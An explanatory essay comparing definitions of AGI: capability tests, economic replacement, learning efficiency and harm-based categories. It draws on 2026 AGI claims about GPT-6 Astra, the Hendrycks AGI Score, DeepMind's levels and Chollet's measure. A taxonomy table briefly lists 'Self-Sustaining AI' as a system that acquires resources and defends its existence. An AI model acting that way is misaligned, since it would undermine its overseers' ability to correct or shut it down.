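# Defining artificial general intelligence: cognitive ability, self-improvement, economic replacement and misuse

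## Where the term AGI comes from and what bundling means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a term for AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks, in most uses at about human level or above. Researchers and companies have never agreed on a more exact definition. Some define AGI by what a system can do, others by whether it can maintain or improve itself, by whether it can replace human workers, or partly by the harm it could enable. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

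Two announcements in September 2026 had this problem. On September 3 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI's arrival that "I think it might be about this model" and ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes a firmer statement from him: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also left it "up to the reader to decide", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra.

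According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man attached a definition or a test. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) instead reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's own definition, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. But Brockman's longer remarks fit the AGI Society's reading better. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting when other people's definitions would be met, and he gave none of his own.

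When Huang declared AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, his test was the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that the September post didn't mention this test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* records. Marcus also asked about Huang's financial incentive, which is real. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The incentive is a reason to be cautious about Huang's claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, and nobody can show that without a definition.

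### Two origins

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The abstract pairs artificial general intelligence with nanotechnology as developments that would reach far beyond the Pentagon's plans for future war. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reproduces the paper's definition in its short guide *AGI*. Under that definition, an artificial general intelligence is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

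Those parts differ in kind. One compares the system with the brain as machinery, one describes an ability, and one covers a set of jobs the system could take over. Gubrud was writing about war and raised the subject only because of its dangers, yet his definition doesn't mention harm. He defined the technology first and argued about its dangers separately.

Around 2002, Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and their circle arrived at the same term for a different purpose. They wanted a name for research on general systems at a time when most of the field built narrow ones, such as programs for chess or speech recognition. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about "real thinking machines" in the lean years of the 1990s was considered "a nutcase". The group's use of the term did not refer to factories or armies, and matching human ability was not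 central to it. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, and his circle fully expected machines to surpass it.

Later definitions have drawn on both origins. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is closer to Gubrud's third clause than to anything in Goertzel's program. The Next Web attributes the wording "generally smarter than humans" to the charter, which differs from this text. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind took an approach closer to Goertzel's and graded systems by how well they perform across a range of non-physical tasks. METR also lists definitions that don't mention ability, such as $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. For its own purposes, it defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including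 projects that take months.

### Four distinctions

Much of the argument over these definitions comes from running together things that can come apart.

A capability is something a system can do, while an effect is something that happens in the world once people use the system. The profit definition is about an effect, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to it for that reason, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A very capable system might also change little if firms are slow to adopt it or regulators keep it out of the jobs it could do. Huang's test of building a billion-dollar company could be about either capability or effects. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that until someone sees one "it's a hypothetical". His first remark is relevant to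 a test of capability, but only the second counts in a test of effects.

The economist Basil Halperin looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. His rule of thumb, in Roytburg's account, is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so a true transformation should show up clearly in the bond market. This seems a reasonable gauge of what investors expect from AI, but it is a weak gauge of what a model can do, because investors may be wrong and rates also move for other reasons. Halperin himself attributes part of their rise since 2021 to spending by the large data-center companies. In September, Brockman cited evidence of both capability and economic effect to support the talk of an AGI era. According to Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra'yı duyurdu*, he pointed to long-unsolved mathematics problems that models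 have now solved and to the use of models to speed up the economy.

Capability also differs from use. Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system, and it often relies on the same ability that makes the system valuable. METR notes that the skills that advance medical research could also help someone design a weapon. In computer security, OpenAI rates Astra as "critical" on its internal risk scale, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that the company limits the strongest of these functions to a small group of trusted testers. An engineer repairing a hospital's network and a thief breaking into it would use the same skill, and restricting access changes which of them can use the model for it. A careful definition has to specify whether the restricted product and the unrestricted model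 count as one system.

Then there is the difference between a definition and its operationalization, that is, the test, threshold and scoring rule that turn the definition into a verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues supply both. Their definition is a single sentence about a well-educated adult, and their operationalization is a large battery of tasks, adapted from psychological testing, that yields an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100%. A definition can be sound while its test is poor, and small choices in the test can matter a great deal. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, are a good case. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* observes, nothing about the model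 changed between the two runs. Had somebody set the bar for AGI at 90%, the choice of set-up would have decided the matter. (ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, does not treat either score as proof of AGI.)

A test can also be stricter than the definition it serves. Roytburg presents a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, as a way to make the well-educated adult standard concrete. One task is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adult could do that, so a system might meet the definition and still fail this task, though it needs only eight of the ten to pass. An expert in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* raises the more general worry that a high score establishes strong performance on the benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence. That seems right, though it is more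 a reason to state the definition alongside the score than a reason not to test. The AGI Society's review of proposed tests, which go back to Turing's imitation game, concludes that none is generally accepted.

Generality is separate from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but people could ask them to do almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses generality as the only criterion and told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that a model can't predict the next word of arbitrary text without learning a good deal about the world, and that the set of possible requests then becomes open-ended. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, thinks today's models still aren't general enough, because a truly intelligent system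 would not have to read the entire Internet first. Bach appears to use "general" to mean efficient at learning, while Agüera y Arcas uses it to mean the range of things a trained model can attempt.

DeepMind's 2023 framework rates AI systems separately on breadth and performance. Its five performance levels run from "Emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. It classed ChatGPT, as it was then, as "Emerging AGI" because it was broad but performed below the median skilled adult in most domains. In everyday use, people no longer separate breadth from performance. Agüera y Arcas says many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call superintelligence.

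### Seven kinds of AI

Near the end of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues try to keep such meanings apart by naming and defining seven kinds of "strategically relevant" AI, including AGI.

| Kind | What the system does or can do | What the name picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineers and produces new, virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic | A harm |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Designs and carries out multi-stage cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure | A harm |
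| Self-Sustaining AI | Operates indefinitely on its own, acquires resources and defends its existence | Persistence |
| AGI | Matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency | Parity with people |
| Recursive AI | Conducts all of AI research and development without human input and produces markedly better systems | A research function |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest | A degree |
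| Replacement AI | Does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, physical tasks included, so that human labor becomes economically obsolete | A market effect |

Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI are named for harms but defined by abilities. A system could qualify as Pandemic AI without anyone ever releasing a pathogen. Replacement AI is the only kind whose definition explicitly includes an effect, and whether a system meets it depends on prices and wages as well as on what the system can do. AGI has no economic or physical condition in this scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its actuators.

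### Two senses of bundling

Bundling means putting into one definition, or onto one scale, properties that could occur separately. The two cases have different consequences.

Suppose a definition of AGI requires a system to match a well-educated adult across a broad set of cognitive tests and to cost less per hour than a person, who costs, say, $40. Alder passes the tests but costs $200 an hour. Birch costs $2 an hour but can only process invoices. Cedar passes the tests and costs $15 an hour. Alder and Cedar would both be AGI under the cognitive condition alone, but only Cedar meets both conditions. If electricity prices then rise and push Cedar's cost to $45 an hour, no system is AGI under the joint definition, even though none has lost any ability.

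Adding a condition can only exclude systems, so a joint definition puts the arrival of AGI at the same date or later. It also makes forecasts harder to interpret. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some system will meet the cognitive condition by 2030, and a 50% chance that one will meet the cost condition, the chance that a single system meets both can't exceed 50%. It could be far lower, because different systems might meet the two conditions, as with Alder and Birch. And if a system doesn't qualify as AGI, that result alone doesn't show which condition it failed.

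A joint definition can still be reasonable. Gubrud cared about what armies and factories could use, so a system that reasoned well but was useless to them would have been irrelevant to his purpose. OpenAI's charter joins autonomy to performance at work, and a company that wants to sell systems that work unsupervised has reason to care about both. Several of the seven kinds also have joint definitions. For example, a system counts as Self-Sustaining AI only if it keeps running, acquires resources and defends itself.

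The other sense of bundling is treating a list of kinds of AI as a scale, on which a system that reaches one level has also passed those below it. Hendrycks and colleagues number their seven kinds from Pandemic AI to Replacement AI, but they don't claim that the numbers form such a scale, and they write that some kinds can arrive before or after AGI. A scale roughly fits AGI and Superintelligence, since both concern cognitive performance and Superintelligence requires much more of it. It doesn't fit most other pairs. A system built only for biology might design a dangerous pathogen but be unable to follow a film. A system with every ability of a well-educated adult need not know how to engineer a virus, because most well-educated adults don't. A superintelligence without cheap robots would not be Replacement AI, because people would still do the plumbing.

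Hendrycks and colleagues think that Recursive AI could lead to Superintelligence, but this prediction might turn out wrong. A scale that put one directly below the other would build the prediction into its numbering. It would also cause practical problems. A government that attached safety duties to "level four and above" on such a scale would exempt a Pandemic AI that fell short of AGI and impose the duties on an AGI that had no dangerous skill in biology.

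## Defining AGI by cognitive ability

Under a capability-based definition, whether a system is AGI depends only on what it can do, not on its inner workings, price, users or effect on the economy.

The main attraction of defining AGI by cognitive ability is that developers can test for it before a model is deployed. They can check whether a finished model writes working code, follows the plot of a film or remembers a conversation from the day before. They can't test in the same way whether it will put accountants out of work, because that depends on wages, licensing rules and how quickly firms reorganize. A definition that can be applied only after the layoffs is also of little use to anyone who wanted to prepare for them. The Google DeepMind paper *Position*, usually called "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), makes this a principle, holding that a definition should concern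 potential and not deployment. For example, a definition may require that a system could substitute for workers, but not that it has done so. If actual replacement were required, a parliament could postpone AGI indefinitely by banning its use, even if a working system already existed in a laboratory.

Classifying a system by its capability also gives a stable result. Higher electricity prices changed Cedar's classification under the joint definition, but they can't change one based on capability alone. The classification also doesn't depend on whether a country licenses the system.

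Defining AGI only by ability also avoids some questions that nobody knows how to answer. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI or something close to it. One was the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", the idea that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. They set it aside because scientists don't agree on how to test a machine for consciousness. They also rejected Gubrud's comparison with the brain as a requirement, because today's language models succeed without learning the way people do.

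One weakness of this approach is that what a system can do depends partly on who is operating it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, "Expert" because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice because ordinary users struggled to write the instructions that produced its best work. Skilled users sold such instructions on a marketplace. A capability test therefore has to specify the tools, the instructions and how practiced the operator is. This makes the test harder to write, but its result still doesn't depend on prices or laws.

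### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues say an AGI must match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", by which they mean the breadth and depth of that adult's abilities. Their test for this draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human cognition.

CHC theory grew out of factor analysis, in which psychologists give many tests to a large group of people and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be good at holding a shopping list in mind, and vocabulary is a weaker guide to either, the two memory tests probably draw on a common underlying ability, or factor. Factor analysis estimates how few such factors could account for the whole pattern of scores. CHC theory arranges the results of more than a century of this work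 in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction or spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given one-to-one now follow this layout, explicitly or implicitly.

The AGI Score uses ten broad abilities and gives each of them 10 points out of 100. A score of 100% signifies AGI.

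| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
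| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape with its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Work out 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3 | 3 |
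| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability consists of narrower abilities, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, includes induction (4 points), deduction (2), understanding what other people believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). The adaptation task comes from a classic card-sorting test in which players have to infer an unstated sorting rule from being told whether each choice is right or wrong. GPT-5 earned half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest, for a total of 7 out of 10.

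People do the grading by hand, without a fixed set of questions or an answer key. For each task description, a grader tries the system on examples and on the best benchmarks then available, and judges whether it can do the task. A good benchmark result is usually necessary for full marks but not sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions to catch a model that has memorized the answers. They accept that two graders may arrive at different totals and leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable.

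Unlike a fixed benchmark, this definition remains usable when test questions leak or models outgrow them, but it is less precise. If one grader gives a new model 94% and another gives it 97%, the method has no way to determine which is right, so a gap that small shouldn't count for much.

Besides physical skills, the score leaves out specialized knowledge and economic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure what well-educated people can commonly do, not the combined expertise of all educated people. A system could reach 100% without being able to read a brain scan or draft a merger agreement, and they warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation. But they also say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, which is more than a college degree implies. The tests include calculus, sketching and keeping a musical beat, so many graduates would probably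 lose points somewhere, though it's unclear how many. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### What the two scores show

Both profiles are jagged, but the pattern changed between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, accounted for another 10. So a third of the progress on this measure came from a wider range of abilities and had little to do with better reasoning about text.

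The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since a model that stores nothing from its experience has to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers work around the gap with very long context windows, which let the model hold a huge amount of text in working memory, and around unreliable recall by letting the model search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long context windows take a lot of computation and, in their view, won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

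In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, and shouldn't be applied to GPT-6 Astra or other 2026 models. When the paper came out, its team thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year because hallucination, continual learning and several other problems were unsolved. The site can't be used to check that prediction because it has no scores for newer models.

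### How the total is calculated

If the maximum for each ability is 100 instead of 10, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, point for point. A perfect score in mathematics and a zero in memory storage count the same as 50 in each.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5 gets 0 because it scores zero on memory storage. GPT-4, which has four zeros, also gets 0. GPT-5's scores therefore put it either more than halfway to AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, or at 0, depending on which mean is used.

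Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice because cognitive abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term storage, so the weakest ability may limit the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, comparing a mind to an engine constrained by its weakest components. That comparison fits poorly with a total score that lets strong abilities compensate for weak ones.

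Fourati's alternative uses the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ it is

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*₁₀*ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. For example, if one system scores 50 and 50 on two abilities and another scores 90 and 10, both have an arithmetic mean of 50. The second system's geometric mean is 30 and its harmonic mean is 18, while both of these means are 50 for the first system.

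Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

In the table, Fourati takes GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58, one point above the published total. The geometric mean is 16 instead of 0 because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. The tenth root of that replacement value is a factor in the result, so using a value a thousand times smaller would cut the 16 in half. The combined score of 24 also depends partly on the replacement value.

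The geometric mean is also too sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 on memory storage instead of 0, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to about 39, while its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a point. People grading by hand can't reliably tell a 0 from a 1. Near zero, the geometric mean mostly reflects whether a system has any of its weakest ability, and is a poor measure of how much it has.

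Which abilities count as essential also matters. Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each of the ten abilities and finds that GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60 to nearly zero, because the model scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and the sounds of speech. But a person who can't keep a beat can still understand a lecture, and a deaf person can have general intelligence despite scoring zero for hearing. The bottleneck argument is convincing for memory storage, which other abilities rely on, but not for every item on the list, and the formula treats them all alike.

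As outside support for GPT-5's score of 24, Fourati points out that two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24 than to 58. For GPT-4, Fourati uses a different benchmark, on which the model scored 6%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced a different match.

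The choice among these rules doesn't affect when AGI arrives under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a system with 100 in every ability scores 100 under all of them. The disagreement is about how to describe systems that fall short, and it would become serious only if someone set the bar lower, say at 90%. A system with no long-term memory could then qualify on the arithmetic mean. Hendrycks and colleagues give this case as a reason to report the whole profile along with the total, and Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence.

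### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists ask people to repeat a string of digits to measure their working memory. The test is useful because people who do well on it also tend to do well at other things that need working memory. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The evidence for this test's validity comes from people, and it may not carry over to a machine that has read the test or that reaches the answer in a way no human does. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might lack validity for computing systems, and said researchers should check each one before using it.

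Hendrycks and colleagues don't list this limitation. They concede that their weights are one choice among many, that their examples are in English and culturally specific, that they leave out some faculties and that the total score can mislead. Their best answers, elsewhere in the paper, are to test narrow abilities separately, so that a strength doesn't mask a weakness, and not to treat success on one dataset as proof. Rewording the questions also helps against memorization. These precautions are sensible, but they show only that the system can really do the task, not that the task indicates the same broad ability in a machine as in a person.

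The AGI Score could be defended more modestly, as a checklist of things well-educated adults can do, with CHC theory only helping to make sure that the list has no large gaps. Remembering yesterday's conversation, for example, is useful whatever it implies about other abilities. The objection is then much weaker, but the word "general" is also harder to justify, because a high score no longer gives much reason to expect success on tasks outside the list.

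In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the correlations between abilities. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences in their scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether AI models show the same pattern. He treated the models as test-takers and collected results for 39 of them on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025.

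AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate with one another, more strongly than people's test scores do. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlapping data, all 28 pairs correlate positively. Across five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, science and code, with complete data for 19 models, one common factor accounts for 90% of the variation. Part of this is because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer subtracts the trend over time, the common factor still accounts for 77%.

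The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. On a set of four benchmarks, the common factor explains 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 on. The last period begins when companies started releasing models that work through a problem step by step before answering. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialized, but says that four models are too few to confirm this statistically. When he adds models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the share of variation explained hardly changes and ends at 93%. Scores near the top of a benchmark also vary less, which could weaken the correlations and lower the share without any change in the models' abilities.

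Krakauer finds another sign of specialization after removing the common factor from the five-benchmark set. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. That average is weak evidence of specialization, because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so what is left after removing it must sum to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that sum to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25. The grouping is more interesting, since competition mathematics and advanced science questions are still positively correlated, as are simple word problems and coding, while the two groups are negatively correlated with each other.

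All the benchmarks in these sets are text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or code. Strong correlations among them give no reason to expect that a model good at mathematics will also retain new information. GPT-5 is a counterexample, with full marks for mathematics in the AGI Score and none for memory storage. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. They too found a common factor, accounting for about 66% of the variation, but concluded that it reflects achievement more than intelligence. The models resembled people who have learned a great deal, but showed little sign of being able to reason through unfamiliar problems. The data predate most reasoning models, so this part of the conclusion may no longer hold. The distinction between having learned a lot and being good at learning is still important, and Chollet's definition, discussed below, is based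 on it.

### DeepMind's levels and its ten faculties

Hendrycks and colleagues set a single threshold for AGI, while Morris and colleagues prefer a series of levels, modeled on those that engineers use for self-driving cars. The previous section described the lowest and highest levels. Between them, a Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso system the 99th. An AGI has to reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at a few. The same levels apply to narrow systems within their own field. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as Superhuman Narrow AI.

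Who counts as a "skilled adult" depends on the task. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. By the same logic, the comparison group would be doctors for diagnosing disease and lawyers for contracts. Nobody is as good as the median professional at most of the things professionals do, so if the tasks include much specialized work, even a Competent AGI would outclass any single person, a result Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid. If the tasks are everyday ones, the two standards are similar.

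Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a system has to pass, whether any are compulsory, or what share is enough, though they expect that share to be very high and short of 100%. They say that testers can refute a claim that a system is AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, including open-ended ones that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score. They give special weight to metacognition, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, on the grounds that no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use.

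Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully independent agent. Greater ability makes higher autonomy feasible, but designers and users choose how much to allow. A company could sell the same model as a tool that drafts letters when asked and as an agent that runs a mailbox unsupervised, and the model's AGI level would be the same in both products. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, so one might argue that only the second product qualifies under it. For a definition of ability, keeping autonomy separate seems better, because otherwise changing a product's settings could change whether the model counts as AGI.

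Critics have focused on what the framework leaves unspecified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well definitions of AGI would work for judging claims, gives the framework high marks for stating the roles of generality and autonomy. It gives only partial marks for the percentile levels, which need further specification, and for revision, because no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or benchmarks. A laboratory could therefore adjust the standard just when its own system is being judged. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the framework divides performance into several levels but sorts breadth into only "narrow" and "general". They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and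 how varied these are.

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, filled part of the gap. They named ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The last two combine several of the others. The team proposed testing a system on private tasks that it can't have seen. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

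This approach addresses the complaint about missing human comparisons, but it also changes the comparison group. The sample would be representative of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, rather than made up of specialists in each task. Beating that group's median on all ten faculties would be a much lower bar than Competent AGI if Competent AGI means matching doctors at medicine and lawyers at law.

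Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues in ways that would affect a total score. For example, Burnell and colleagues think developers should measure speed, but they don't make it a faculty because response time depends partly on hardware and network connections. If Hendrycks and colleagues' total left out speed, GPT-5 would have 54 of the remaining 90 points, or 60%, while GPT-4 would stay at 27%. Burnell and colleagues avoid having to weight the faculties by reporting a profile with no grand total. They still have to choose how to average tasks into a score for each faculty.

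So far this is a plan for a test, and the profiles in the paper describe invented systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also warn that a dataset may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to test. In their view, a system that falls behind people in any one of the ten faculties would clearly not match the generality of human intelligence. It is plausible that a weak faculty would lead to failure at real work, but that link still needs evidence.

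### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks tests of skill are a poor measure of intelligence. According to the ARC Prize website, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and the resulting performance hides how well the system copes with anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it had and how different the new situations were from the old. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

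Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had offered a formal measure of machine intelligence in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate, and simpler ones count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The definition does not refer to people or to any list of human abilities. The sum is impossible to calculate exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program.

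An agent that learns fast will collect more reward on this measure, so learning counts indirectly. But an agent whose designers built in the right behavior gets the same score if it collects the same reward. Chollet's formula, which uses the same branch of mathematics, gives a lower score to a system that needed more built-in knowledge. Roughly, it divides the difficulty of the generalization by the sum of prior knowledge and experience that the system needed to reach a given skill, then averages over the tasks. If two systems both solve 80 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, one after ten practice examples and the other after ten million, the first scores far higher on Chollet's formula. The two would score mostly the same on the AGI Score and DeepMind's levels, apart from any difference detected by their tests of learning.

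Chollet's idea captures something that many people mean by intelligence, and it is close to Joscha Bach's complaint about today's models. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole of this broad notion reduces to it. One of its speakers also objects that intelligence is a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. An old scholar who no longer learns quickly but still reasons well about everything she knows would be a difficult case for Chollet's definition.

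Measurement is also difficult. It isn't obvious how to count a person's prior knowledge, which includes whatever evolution built into the brain, or how to compare a childhood of seeing and touching with trillions of words of text. The ARC puzzles address this indirectly by relying only on knowledge that their designers consider close to innate, and by making each puzzle new. A model that does well has coped with novelty, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much training on similar puzzles helped.

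Chollet's question about how efficiently a system learns is the right one for predicting what the system could do next year if given a new kind of job. The origin of a skill hardly matters for judging what the system can do now, because a model that learned chemistry inefficiently still knows chemistry.

### Where the definitions disagree

Two hypothetical systems, Elm and Fir, differ in how much they know and how well they learn. Elm's developers trained it on a vast amount of material, and it earns full marks for nine of the ten abilities in the AGI Score. However, it stores nothing from one session to the next, and it needs thousands of practice rounds to learn a kind of task that its training didn't cover, where a person needs a few. Fir learns new skills as quickly as people do and remembers them, but its developers have taught it little, and it knows no calculus and hardly any history.

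| Definition | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | 90%, so not AGI | Well short of 100%, so not AGI |
| Levels of AGI | Competent or only Emerging, depending on the tasks and on how much learning counts | Probably Emerging |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Not AGI | AGI |

Whether Elm meets the definition by Morris and colleagues depends on questions they left open. Elm passes most of the tasks if memory storage and new skills are a small part of a long list, but it fails if learning new skills is compulsory, however well it does elsewhere. On the later proposal by Burnell and colleagues, Elm's profile would show a deep dip at memory and probably another at learning.

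If the developers added a memory that works across sessions and Elm's score rose to 100%, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to call it AGI. Chollet would not, because Elm would still learn new skills far less efficiently than a person. Morris and colleagues might call it Competent AGI, but their list of tasks could include specialized know-how, which the AGI Score leaves out. Chollet can call Fir AGI before it has learned much, much as people consider a bright child intelligent, but Fir would not meet the other two definitions until it had learned the knowledge and skills they require.

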